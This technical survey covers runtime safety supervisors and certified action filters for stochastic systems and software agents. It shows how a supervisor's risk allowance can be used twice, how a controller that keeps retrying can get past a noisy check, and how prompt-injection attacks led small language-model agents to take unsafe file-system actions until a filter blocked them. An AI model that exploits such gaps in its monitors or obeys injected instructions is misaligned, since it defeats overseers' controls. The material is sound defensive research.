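At the start, $P_0$ is 1. If the plant applies "go" and the fallback then takes over, the risk is 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.10. The survival probability is 0.90, exactly the required value, so the supervisor accepts.

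If the plant reaches G, $P_1$ is 0.95. The controller proposes "hard", which has a 5% risk. The product is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the supervisor accepts this input too.

If the plant reaches B, even the input "gentle" gives only 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the supervisor refuses every input and uses the fallback. The fallback also applies "gentle" and fails with probability 0.10.

The failure probability of the whole run is therefore

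$$0.05+0.45\times0.05+0.50\times0.10=0.1225$$

which is above the limit. The result does not depend on "go" only just passing. For any tolerated risk from 0.10 up to just below 0.1225, the supervisor makes the same decisions and exceeds the limit. This is a check of the rule as the 2019 paper states it, and not a published refutation.

The error is at the end of the proof. Zhong and colleagues correctly show that the survival probability is at least the product along the least favourable history. In the example, that history leads to B and its product is 0.855, below the true survival probability of 0.8775. They then wrongly state that the supervisor keeps this product at or above $1-\rho$ for every history. The supervisor enforces the inequality only when it accepts an input. When it refuses one, it applies the fallback's input, which may fail the same test, as it does in B.

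The 2022 proof makes the same assumption for all histories, and the 2021 proof makes it for good prefixes. With an exact model and no opponent, the 2022 rule and the 2021 rule for bad prefixes reduce to the 2019 rule, so the example exceeds their limits too. A similar example exceeds the limit for good prefixes. Suppose the first input leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the fallback is certain to complete the task from one and has an 80% chance from the other. The supervisor tolerates a 10% chance of failure, so it accepts the first input. In the better state, it then accepts an input with a 90% chance of completing the task, which makes the overall chance of failure 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

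In both cases, the supervisor uses the same risk allowance twice. It accepts "go" because the fallback has no risk in G, which offsets the 10% risk in B. If the plant then reaches G, the supervisor allows more risk there. Runs that reach B still have their 10% risk, so the total exceeds the limit.

The excess can be much larger if the plant can enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose that a car can wait or cut into traffic. Each time it cuts in, it has a 10% chance of ending up in a position where a crash at the next step is certain, and otherwise it is out of danger again. Cutting in never causes a crash in the same step, so $P_k$ stays at 1 as long as the car is out of danger. If the supervisor tolerates a 10% risk, it accepts the first attempt and, for the same reason, every later one. After ten attempts, the probability of a crash is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

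Zhong and colleagues avoid this extreme in their 2019 tests by choosing a horizon short enough that the fallback fails with probability at most $\rho$ from every safe state. The theorems do not include this condition, but adding it gives a weaker guarantee that the failure probability is at most $2\rho-\rho^2$, a little under twice the tolerated risk.

Accepting an input never takes $P_k$ below $1-\rho$. Only a refusal can do that, and the supervisor then refuses every later input, so the fallback runs to the end. Just before that refusal, $P_k$ is at least $1-\rho$, and the system survives the rest of the run under the fallback with probability at least $1-\rho$, so the product of the two is at least $(1-\rho)^2$. In histories where $P_k$ never falls below $1-\rho$, the final product is at least $1-\rho$, which also satisfies this bound. The survival probability of the whole run is an average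 of these products, so it is at least $(1-\rho)^2$ too.

For the room, this guarantees a failure probability of at most 1.99% in the finite model, instead of 1%. The measured 0.98% is consistent with either figure. The simulations may have stayed within the target because nearly all of the fallback's risk in the room comes in the first step, which leaves the controller little good luck to exploit later. The simulations also used one fixed controller per test. A controller trained to get as many of its inputs accepted as possible might exceed the target.

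### A risk budget

The supervisor can close the gap by setting a risk limit for each possible next state before the plant moves. It then tracks a risk budget $b_k$ instead of the product $P_k$. The budget starts at $\rho$, which must be at least the fallback's failure probability from the initial state.

The supervisor computes $r_k(x_k,u)$ as before and accepts the input if this risk is at most $b_k$. Otherwise it applies the fallback's input. Let $r$ be the risk of whichever input it applies, and $f$ the part of that risk that comes from failing immediately. The amount left over is $b_k-r$. Each safe next state $x'$ receives the fallback's risk there plus an equal share of what is left:

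$$b_{k+1}(x')=V_{k+1}^{\min}(x')+\frac{b_k-r}{1-f}$$

Dividing by $1-f$ excludes runs that have already failed, since they need no share. If $f$ is 1, no run survives, so there is nothing to share out.

Every budget is at least the fallback's risk in that state, so the fallback's input is always affordable. The rest of the proof is by induction, working backwards from the horizon. The claim is that a run in any safe state fails with probability at most its budget, whatever the controller proposes. At the horizon a safe run can no longer fail, so the claim holds. If it holds at step $k+1$, the failure probability from step $k$ is at most

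$$f+\sum_{x'\notin X_u}T(x'\mid x_k,u)\left(V_{k+1}^{\min}(x')+\frac{b_k-r}{1-f}\right)=r+(b_k-r)=b_k$$

The first term and the fallback's risks add up to $r$, and the shares add up to the amount left over. The claim therefore holds at every step, and the whole run fails with probability at most $\rho$ in the model. If $f$ is 1, then $r$ is also 1, and the budget must already have been at least 1.

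In the example, "go" uses the entire budget of 0.10. G receives the fallback's risk of 0, and B receives 0.10.

| | History-based rule | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" at the start | Accept: 0.90 meets 0.90 | Accept: needs 0.10, has 0.10 |
| "Hard" in G | Accept: 0.9025 exceeds 0.90 | Refuse: needs 0.05, has 0 |
| "Gentle" in B | Refuse: 0.855 is below 0.90 | Accept: needs 0.10, has 0.10 |
| Failure probability of the run | 0.1225 | 0.10 |

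The budget rule also stops the car after its first attempt to cut in, because the amount left over is then zero. It needs no more memory or computation than the original, since the supervisor still stores one number and computes one sum over the cells. The same sharing should also work for an approximate model if the 2021 recursion replaces the exact one and the budget includes $\delta$ at each step.

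Equal shares are simple but can leave some of the tolerated risk unused. With a tolerated risk of 0.13 in the example, 0.03 is left after "go", so each state's share is 0.03/0.95, or about 0.032. This is too little for "hard" in G, which needs 0.05, and B's share goes unused. If G received all the remaining risk, its budget would be 0.03/0.45, or about 0.067. The supervisor could then accept "hard", and the total risk would be 0.1225, within the limit.

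The proof works for any division in which the shares, weighted by the probabilities of the states, add up to no more than the amount left over. An engineer with logs of the controller could therefore give larger shares to states where the controller often proposes risky but useful inputs. A poor guess would cause more refusals but would not make the system less safe. The supervisor must fix the shares before the plant moves. If it waited and gave everything to the state that occurred, it would repeat the original mistake.

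A log of supervised runs also differs from a log of the controller alone, because the fallback's inputs replace the ones the supervisor refused. A later section covers how this affects estimates.

### When the check itself can be wrong

With an exact model and exact states, the supervisor makes the same decision each time it checks the same input. Proposing all 25 heater settings in turn would not help a controller get around the check, since the proof covers any input that fits the budget. Many practical checks are less reliable. A supervisor that estimates an input's risk from a few simulated runs or with a neural network might sometimes accept a dangerous input by mistake.

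Zhong and colleagues consider a single proposal per step. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, examine controllers that try again after a refusal, as a language-model planner often does. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of approving a dangerous input, every proposal is dangerous, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least one of $n$ proposals gets through is

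$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The controller does not need to be hostile for this to happen. If the errors always occur together, retrying makes no difference, and in the worst case the probability is $0.05n$, up to a maximum of 1.

Wan and colleagues recommend that the supervisor choose the full set of permitted inputs before it sees any proposal. An error then means that the set contains at least one dangerous input. They prove that the probability of such an error equals the highest probability with which any controller could get a dangerous input accepted, including a controller that knows the true state, the noise so far and the permitted set. Limiting the error probability for each input separately does not guarantee the same limit on this probability.

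Over a run, these errors add up. If the set at step $t$ contains a dangerous input with probability at most $\alpha_t$, whatever happened earlier, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\sum_{t}\alpha_t+\eta$$

where $\eta$ covers the risk that remains even if every permitted set is correct, such as the chance that the fallback fails. With 40 steps, an error probability of 0.0001 at each and an $\eta$ of 0.006, the bound is 1%. An operator can replace the controller in the middle of a run without changing this figure, provided the controller has no way around the supervisor.

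To apply the bound, Wan and colleagues keep a "sequential risk ledger", which splits the error probability into errors in estimating the state and errors in computing the permitted set. If the computation is deterministic, the second part is zero, and all the statistical risk comes from estimating the state. The supervisor can then use a region that contains the true state throughout the run with high probability, and permit only inputs that are safe everywhere in that region.

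The ledger adds up and limits the supervisor's chances of making a mistake. The risk from the plant's own randomness is included in $\eta$, which an engineer must establish in advance for every possible controller. The risk budget tracks and limits this risk using the states the plant reaches and the inputs it receives, but it relies on the supervisor's model and sensors being correct. A system with noisy sensors therefore needs both the ledger and the budget. The budget rule could supply part of $\eta$ if the engineer treats the remaining budget as part of the state.

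Better calculation cannot make up for sensors that leave the state unclear. Wan and colleagues consider two states that call for different decisions, and measure how well the sensors can distinguish them by a number $\delta$ (not the model error above), from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. If the supervisor permits a dangerous input with probability at most $\alpha$, and has to permit the useful one with probability at least $1-\beta$, then

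$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge1$$

Suppose the budget in the example allows "hard" in G but not in B, and the two states look identical to the sensors. A supervisor that permits "hard" in B at most 5% of the time can also permit it in G at most 5% of the time. If the readings were partly distinguishable, with $\delta = 0.5$, it could permit "hard" in G at most 55% of the time.

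## A bound from logs that holds for any controller

The supervisor needs an accurate model of the plant, which engineers rarely have for a software agent. They may know that a "write" call either succeeds or returns an error, but not how often it does each. Baheri and Wei estimate such probabilities from logs and allow for the error in the estimates. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability of every controller that keeps to a list of permitted actions, even if a different controller produced the logs.

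### From transcripts to rows

One of the test environments is a simulated file system. An agent has to change a file in a production directory after obtaining confirmation, and it can read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt. Four yes-or-no facts describe the plant: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. These give 16 states and, with the six actions, 96 combinations of state and action.

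Each combination has its own row in the transition kernel, which lists the probabilities of the next states. For example, when the agent reads a file without having confirmation, it obtains confirmation half the time. Any call misfires with probability 0.12. The method has to estimate the rows from the log, without being given either probability.

A filter between the agent and its tools lists the permitted actions in each state, which always include HALT. The lists stay fixed during a run, and the bound counts every permitted action in every state, so a controller cannot use the same risk allowance twice, which the fallback-based rule allows.

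If the agent proposes a forbidden call, the filter can either halt the run, or block the call and ask again. In the tests with language models, it asks again but halts the run at the fourth refusal in a row. A blocked call changes nothing in the file system and does not count as a step. The agent and the refusal rule together form a controller that makes only calls on the list, so the bound covers them.

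### The uncertainty in each row

The estimate for a row is the share of recorded visits that led to each next state. Suppose the engineer has listed $k$ possible next states for the row and uses $n_0$ visits. There are $R$ rows in total, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the estimates mislead. The true probabilities then lie within a distance

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

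of the estimated ones in every row at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The distance between two rows is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

The term $2^k-2$ counts the groups of next states to check. For example, three next states form six groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all three. The observed share of each group differs from its true probability by $\beta/2$ or more in a given direction with probability at most $e^{-n_0\beta^2/2}$. Multiplying this bound by the number of groups and the number of rows, then setting the result equal to $\delta$, gives the formula.

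With 1,000 visits, three next states, 200 rows and a 5% error probability, the logarithm is $\ln(6\times200/0.05)=\ln 24{,}000$, or about 10.09, and $\beta$ is about 0.142. An increase in one entry requires an equal decrease elsewhere, so at most half of $\beta$, or 7.1 percentage points of probability, can move from one next state to another.

The formula requires the number of visits to a row to be fixed in advance, but in a working agent's log, that number may depend on what happened during the visits. Suppose an agent repeats a call until it succeeds and then never makes it again. If the call succeeds half the time, half of all logs contain one visit, with a success rate of 100%, and a quarter contain two visits, with a rate of 50%. The recorded success rate averages 69% over all such logs.

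Baheri and Wei avoid this by choosing $n_0$ before looking at the log. They use exactly the first $n_0$ visits to each row and discard the rest. With $n_0=1$ in the example, the estimate averages 50%, the true value.

If a row has fewer than $n_0$ visits, the method treats it as fully unknown and allows any probabilities over its listed next states. Using the available visits could bring the bias back. With $n_0=2$ in the example, the logs with too few visits are exactly those in which the first call succeeded. This treatment loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

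An engineer who has already seen the counts can no longer choose $n_0$ independently of them. In that case, Baheri and Wei recommend using either separate runs for the certificate or confidence bounds that hold at every sample size at once.

### The worst kernel and the worst controller

Let $D(x)$ be the permitted actions in state $x$, and $C_{x,u}$ the set of rows within the allowed distance of the estimate for action $u$. A row that missed its sample budget has the larger set described above. The bound comes from the recursion

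$$\overline V_k(x)=\max_{u\in D(x)}\;\max_{q\in C_{x,u}}\;\sum_{x'}q(x')\,\overline V_{k+1}(x')$$

with the value 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a safe halt. The outer maximum chooses the worst permitted action, as in the earlier bound over all controllers. The inner one chooses the worst probabilities that the log does not rule out.

To find the inner maximum, the engineer sorts the next states by risk and moves as much probability as the distance allows from the safest to the most dangerous. Suppose the estimated probabilities are 0.80 for a harmless state, 0.19 for a state with a 20% risk, and 0.01 for an unsafe state. The estimated risk is $0.19\times0.20+0.01=0.048$. Moving 0.071 from the harmless state to the unsafe one raises it to 0.119.

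With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the log, the result bounds the failure probability of every controller that uses only inputs the filter allows, including controllers with memory. The confidence statement is about the plant's rows, which do not depend on the filter, so the engineer can use the same log to design the filter and to certify it.

To design a filter, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every action, then remove one action at a time until the bound is within a chosen risk budget. They rank the candidates by the reduction in risk per unit of lost usefulness. They measure an action's usefulness by how often a goal-directed reference controller uses it. Where possible, they avoid removals that make the goal unreachable. The procedure always ends with a certified filter because a filter that permits only HALT has no risk, but it may not find the least restrictive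 one.

In the small example plant, "stop" at the start and "gentle" in G always end the run safely. Suppose the engineer knows this and has to estimate the other four rows. The table gives the 95% bounds, assuming the recorded frequencies equal the true probabilities and the engineer set a budget of 1,000 or 100,000 visits per row in advance.

| Filter | True worst case | Three logged runs | 1,000 visits per row | 100,000 visits per row |
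|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits everything | 0.3725 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.383 |
| Forbids "hard" in B | 0.1225 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.133 |
| Forbids "hard" in G and B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.108 |
| Permits only "stop" at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three runs, all four rows are below budget, so any filter that permits "go" gets a bound of 1. With a hundred times as many visits, the bound's excess over the true worst case falls to about a tenth.

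### The assumptions

The confidence level covers only sampling error. The rest of the guarantee depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Given the facts and the action, the rest of the transcript does not improve the prediction of the next state | The effect of a deletion depends on whether a backup exists, and no fact records this |
| The plant responds in the same way whichever controller acts | A server gives one model wider access than another |
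| The list of possible next states in each row is complete | A "write" call can fill the disk, but the list contains only success and error |
| Harm is permanent | A monitor resets its record of harm after someone restores the file |
| Halting is always safe | Halting in the middle of a database migration leaves the data unusable |

The condition that harm is permanent is the easiest to satisfy, since the engineer can add a fact that records whether harm has ever occurred. Requiring a safe halt is much more restrictive for physical plants. State B of the example plant, for instance, has no safe halt. The recursion still gives a valid bound there, as in the table above, but no filter can remove the risk that remains after "go".

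The certificate can be low only because the engineer rules out most routes to harm before looking at the data, by listing the possible next states. An engineer who is unsure whether the list is complete can add "anything else" as another outcome and count it as unsafe. But the confidence set then has to allow some probability of this outcome, even if it never occurred. With the row sizes used above, that probability could be 7.1% at each step, or 69% over 16 steps.

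The method can tolerate small departures from the Markov assumption. Suppose the next-state probabilities for two transcripts with the same facts differ by a total distance of at most $\eta$. The engineer then adds $\eta$ to every $\beta$, which raises the bound by at most $T\eta/2$ over $T$ steps. If $\eta$ is at most 0.002, the increase over ten steps is at most one percentage point.

### Tests on a grid

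Baheri and Wei checked the certificate on a 7-by-7 grid, where they could calculate the true risk. An agent has 16 steps to move between opposite corners without entering the nine unsafe cells in the middle. Each move goes wrong with probability 0.16. Without a filter, the worst controller enters the unsafe block almost every time.

They generated 100 independent logs at each of two sizes, and built a new filter from each log with a risk budget of 0.10.

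| Episodes in each log | Average certified bound | Average true worst-case risk | Logs where the true risk was within both the bound and the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 | 100 of 100 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 | 100 of 100 |

One hundred successes out of 100 are consistent with the guaranteed 95% success rate, but also with a much higher one. Because the bounds are loose, this test would probably not reveal a small error in the statistics.

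The true risk rises with more data because the procedure can permit more actions while staying within the same budget. Baheri and Wei fixed one filter and recomputed its certificate from larger logs to see how the bound improves. The bound fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000, and the filter's true worst-case risk was 0.009.

The method discards visits beyond the sample budget, which makes the filter more restrictive. The filter built from 12,000 episodes forbids 50.5% of the combinations of state and action, but it would forbid only 25.5% if the method could use every recorded visit.

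### Tests on the file system

The file system logs contain 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did its task competently and never took either of the two routes to harm. Five filters were built from these logs, and each was tested with an adversarial controller. The results are averages over 200 repetitions.

| Filter | Certified bound | Risk with an adversarial controller | Combinations forbidden |
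|---|---|---|---|
| Treats recorded frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certifies only the scripted agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the rows | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Worst case over the confidence sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed the task in 99% of episodes with all five. Treating the recorded frequencies as exact fails in the same way as a fitted chain without smoothing, because the log contains no harmful events. The certificate for the scripted agent alone is correct about that agent, which was harmless, but it gives no guarantee once another controller takes over.

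Baheri and Wei's own filter treats all unseen actions as fully unknown but forbids only those that could lead to harm, which makes it more selective than a simple count. The 4.2% is about four of the 96 combinations, and forbidding these appears to cut every listed route to harm. If so, the estimated probabilities hardly matter, which would explain how the method can give a bound of 0.00 despite several percentage points of uncertainty in each row.

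Baheri and Wei then replaced the scripted agent with language models and kept the filter unchanged. They used three versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weights model from 2024, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each version ran at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely next word, and at temperature 1, where it samples its words at random. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which contained a prompt-injection attack (hidden instructions in the material the agent reads). The table shows the five controllers they report in detail.

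| Controller | Unsafe episodes, no filter | Unsafe episodes, filter | Completed tasks, no filter | Completed tasks, filter | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
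| 7 billion, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

The worst of the seven controllers was unsafe in 84.7% of its episodes without the filter. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The zero-failure rule therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the probability of an unsafe episode of 2% for each controller and 0.29% for their average.

The 7-billion-parameter model was unsafe only under attack. At temperature 0, the attack succeeded in 79.5% of attacked episodes without the filter and in none with it. The filter made the 3-billion-parameter model both safer and more useful. It tended to skip the confirmation step, but when the filter blocked its next call and prompted the model again, it often went back and got confirmation. Halting at the first refusal would have prevented the model from correcting its mistake.

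These episodes mainly test whether the filter works as designed. If the permitted actions cannot lead to harm, neither the model's skill nor the strength of the attack should affect the result, as long as the assumptions hold. The assumptions hold in the simulated file system that Baheri and Wei built, but on an ordinary computer one call can affect another in many more ways.

### Testing the Markov assumption

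An engineer can partly test from the log whether the chosen facts are sufficient. If they are, knowing the previous state as well as the present one should not improve the prediction of the next. For each row with enough data, Baheri and Wei compared the next states that followed different previous states. They set the test so that, on average, at most 5% of the rows it flagged would be false alarms.

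The test flagged none of the 160 rows on the grid and none of the 15 testable rows in the file system. Without the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation, it flagged 4 of 7. The same description then covers agents with and without confirmation, and the previous state helps distinguish them.

A clean result is weak evidence that the facts are sufficient, because the test only covers rows with enough visits, and comparing previous states misses effects that go back further. In the earlier stove example, the agent may have turned the stove on many steps ago, so the previous state would not show who turned it on.

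Looking further back requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action as well as the previous state, no row on the grid had enough visits to test. In the file system without the confirmation fact, the largest measured difference rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the number of flagged rows fell from four to two.

The measured differences are also too coarse to give a useful $\eta$. In the complete file system, the largest was 0.08, well within what chance alone would produce. If the engineer used 0.08 as the tolerance, the bound could rise by 0.40 over the ten steps of an episode. On the grid, with a tolerance of 0.14 and 16 steps, it could rise by more than 1. The true $\eta$ in the file system could also be larger than 0.08, since that is only the largest difference measured.

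If the test finds a problem, the engineer can add a fact and try again, but the new description depends on the log. Baheri and Wei advise using one set of logs to choose the facts and another to compute the certificate.

### Bounds from other kinds of data

Other methods also replace an unknown plant with a set of possible ones. They differ mainly in where their data come from and in whether their guarantees cover one controller or every controller.

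The Gaussian-process method of Jackson and colleagues gives a lower bound on the safety probability that holds for any controller. They train on 1,000 independent samples, each consisting of a state, an input and a noisy measurement of the next state, and divide the safe region into cells. If the predicted next state lies inside a cell by more than the prediction error, the plant almost certainly moves to that cell. If it lies close to a boundary, the probability of moving to that cell may be anywhere from near 0 to near 1. A recursion then computes the lowest safety probability over these ranges and over all inputs.

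In one test, a controller can switch between two sets of linear dynamics at every step. From many starting cells, the method guarantees safety for 1,000 steps however the controller switches. The plant has no random disturbances, so the probabilities reflect only uncertainty about a fixed function. Unlike the samples in a log, the training samples also cover the region independently of any controller.

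In *DARSY*, Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) present a tool for plants with random disturbances. It needs a simulator that an engineer can reset to any state, and a Lipschitz constant, which here limits how much the next state can change per unit change in the present state. For each cell and input, the tool simulates many transitions. It then uses the Lipschitz constant to limit how far each result could have moved if the run had started elsewhere in the same cell. Transitions that would still end in the target cell count towards the lower probability, and those that might end there count towards the upper one.

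The tool's pendulum example has 40,000 cells and three inputs, which makes 120,000 rows. A simulator can supply samples for every row, but an ordinary log would leave most rows empty.

The tool also finds the possible next cells without help from the engineer. It uses a first batch of simulations to list them, and an independent second batch to estimate their probabilities and the probability of leaving the list. It counts any transition off the list as a failure. This adds little to the estimated failure probability because the tool uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are much narrower than Baheri and Wei's sets for rare outcomes. If an outcome never occurred in 1,000 visits, the distance $\beta$ in the earlier example still allows it a probability of 7.1%, while a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound with the same error probability per row allows 0.8%. The Clopper-Pearson bound would also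 be valid for logs if the Markov assumption holds and the number of visits is fixed in advance, so part of the looseness in Baheri and Wei's certificate seems avoidable.

Badings and colleagues use their intervals to compute a policy with a high guaranteed probability of meeting a specification. The guarantee covers only that policy because the recursion uses the best input. If it used the worst input instead, the same intervals could support a bound for every controller.

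Baheri and Wei discuss a 2026 method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that also covers every compliant controller, but it takes a set number of samples per row from a simulator. Baheri and Wei therefore do not claim that covering all controllers is new. Their contribution is a guarantee from ordinary logs, where nobody chose which rows the agent would visit.

Some methods avoid dividing the state space by fitting a barrier function to sampled transitions. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, assume no knowledge of the dynamics or the disturbances. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence and up to a stated error.) Their samples are independent states from the safe region, each with an observed next state. If the fitted function meets its conditions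 on all $N$ samples, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of the states have at least a $1-\alpha_2$ probability of remaining safe for one step. For a function with $m$ adjustable coefficients, this requires

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+m+1\right)$$

When both $\alpha$ values are 0.05, $\delta$ is one in a million and there are four coefficients, $N$ is 15,053. The model has no separate input, so the guarantee covers only one closed loop, and a new controller requires new samples.

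A one-step guarantee gives limited information about a whole run, since a 95% chance of staying safe at each of 40 steps guarantees only about a 13% chance of staying safe throughout. The method also allows 5% of states to have no guarantee, and the closed loop may spend much of its time in those states. Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment at each step, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee the safety of every trajectory.

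They also warn against using the same error probability for several estimates without dividing it among them. If each of 200 rows had a 5% chance of error, ten rows would be wrong on average. Baheri and Wei divide $\delta$ by the number of rows, and Badings and colleagues divide their error probability by the number of intervals.

A guarantee without a time limit is possible if the engineer knows the equations of the closed loop and the disturbances are bounded. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume that the engineer also knows which disturbances can occur, but not how likely they are. They prove that if the dynamics are continuous and the safe region is closed and bounded, the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state only if the region contains a robust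 invariant set. This is a set of states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave.

They first compute such a set from the equations. Then they use independent samples of the disturbance to certify that the system reaches it within $K$ steps, without leaving the safe region on the way, with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$. The number of samples must be at least

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+m\right)$$

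For 15 coefficients, 95% confidence and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, this is about 36,000 samples. If the system needs at most ten steps to reach the set, it stays safe forever with probability at least 99%. This guarantee also covers only one closed loop, because the controller is part of the equations.

| Method | Source of data | What the engineer must know | Controllers covered | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
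| Confidence sets with a filter | Ordinary logs | Possible next states and a safe halt | All that keep to the filter | Finite |
| Gaussian-process intervals | Independent samples of states and inputs | A bound on the unknown function | All | Finite or unlimited |
| Intervals from a simulator | Transitions from chosen states | A Lipschitz constant | The policy the tool computes | Finite or until the task is complete |
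| One-step barrier function | Independent states and their next states | The safe region | The one sampled | One step |
| Barrier function with an invariant set | Independent disturbances | The equations and the possible disturbances | The one in the equations | Unlimited |

### The price of covering every controller

A bound that holds for any controller can be far above the risk of the controller in use. In one grid test, the certificate was 0.072 and the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversarial controller entered the unsafe block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, while a competent controller and one that chose permitted actions at random both had a rate of 0.000. The gap from 0.072 to 0.009 was sampling error, which a longer log would reduce. The rest, from 0.009 to about zero, came from allowing for an adversarial controller, and a longer log would not remove it.

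In other plants, this second part can be much larger. In the example plant, it is 0.25 for the controller that is gentle in B, if the filter permits everything. Forbidding "hard" in B removes this gap without affecting that controller, but a controller that needs a risky action and uses it carefully would become less useful if the filter forbade that action.

An operator who needs a tighter bound for one controller can count how many of its runs with the filter stay safe, but has to start the count again after installing a new controller.

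Larger plants need far more data. Each additional fact doubles the number of states, so 20 facts and six actions give about 6.3 million rows. The confidence sets grow slowly, because the number of rows appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 visits to a row and three next states, $\beta$ rises from 0.14 for 200 rows to 0.20. But 1,000 visits to every row would take more than six billion recorded calls, spread evenly over states that an agent seldom or never reaches in ordinary work. The filter needs no data on actions with no listed route to harm. For any other action, it needs enough visits or must treat the action as fully unknown, which usually means forbidding it.

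## When the log misses the states and inputs that matter

A log can fail to show which input the controller applies in a state that later runs will reach, or how the plant responds to an input there. The three logged runs of the small example plant show neither for state B. An engineer can sometimes find the controller's input in B by running the controller on that state, but can observe how a real plant responds to "hard" in B only by applying "hard" there. The methods described so far depend to different degrees on the log covering the controller's inputs and the plant's responses.

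| Method | Must the log cover the controller's inputs? | Must it cover the plant's responses? | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting safe runs | No | No | None, if the runs are a fair sample |
| Predictors learned from logged runs | Yes | Yes | An arbitrary estimate |
| Bounds over every policy that fits the record | No | No, the engineer knows the plant | A wider interval |
| Supervisor with a safe fallback | No | No, the engineer knows the plant | None |
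| Bound from logs for any controller | No | Yes, for every permitted input that could lead to harm | A higher bound or a stricter filter |

### Counting unseen states as failures

A cautious engineer can assume that any run that leaves the covered states will fail. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) provides most of the mathematics for this, although it was written for a robot that learns about unfamiliar terrain while carrying out a task. A state becomes "known" once the robot has tried every input there often enough to estimate accurately how it responds. Fu and Topcu merge all the unknown states into a single state that the robot can never leave.

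In their model, reaching the merged state counts as a success, which encourages the robot to explore. They prove that, for any policy, the chance of reaching either the target or an unknown state in this smaller model is at least the chance of reaching the target in the real system. A safety engineer can reuse the proof by making the unsafe states the target. The merged state then counts as a failure, and

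$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Pr(\text{failure within the known states}) + \Pr(\text{entering an unknown state})$$

Suppose the engineer knows how the example plant behaves at the start and in G, but not in B. For the controller that chooses "go" and then "hard" in G, the bound is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.5725. The bound over every policy was lower, at 0.3725, because it used the fact that even "hard" fails only 60% of the time in B.

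Without any plant model, three runs are too few to make even the start state known, so the bound is 1. In one of Fu and Topcu's tests, a system with eight states and two inputs needed 274,968 steps before every state was known to the accuracy they wanted. (Even that is probably too few for their theorem. Their printed test compares the permitted error with the variance of each estimated probability, but the width of a confidence interval depends on the standard deviation. When the test declares a probability near 0.5 known, its interval is still over a hundred times wider than the theorem permits. The policies they computed did meet the accuracy target.)

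An engineer without a plant model must also estimate the chance of entering an unseen state from the log. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the share of logged runs that contain a state found in no other run. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain such a state, the estimate is that about 1% of future runs will enter a state missing from the log. Because the method compares each of the $n$ logged runs with the other $n-1$, the estimate's average over all possible logs equals the probability that a new run contains a state missing from $n-1$ earlier ones.

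When states are continuous, exact repeats are so rare that the unadjusted estimate would be close to 1. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method by counting a point as new only if no recorded point lies within a chosen distance.

As with counting failures, the engineer should count whole runs rather than individual steps. In *Missing Mass in Markov Chains*, Skorski (2020) notes that the usual techniques for independent samples do not work for a Markov chain and develops others.

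In the example, the three runs are identical, so none contains a state missing from the others. The Good-Turing estimate is 0, although half of all runs that begin with "go" reach B. Three such runs miss B 12.5% of the time, and the estimate makes no allowance for this. Splitting the log provides one. The engineer lists the states in one part of the log, then counts how many of the $m$ runs in the other part contain an unlisted state. If $s$ of them do, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new run enters an unlisted state is at most

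$$\frac{s}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson bound also applies here and is tighter. When one example run is used to make the list and two are used for the count, the formula gives a 95% bound of 0.87 and Clopper-Pearson gives 0.78, both above the true value of 0.50. If the second part has 300 runs and none contains an unlisted state, the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 1%.

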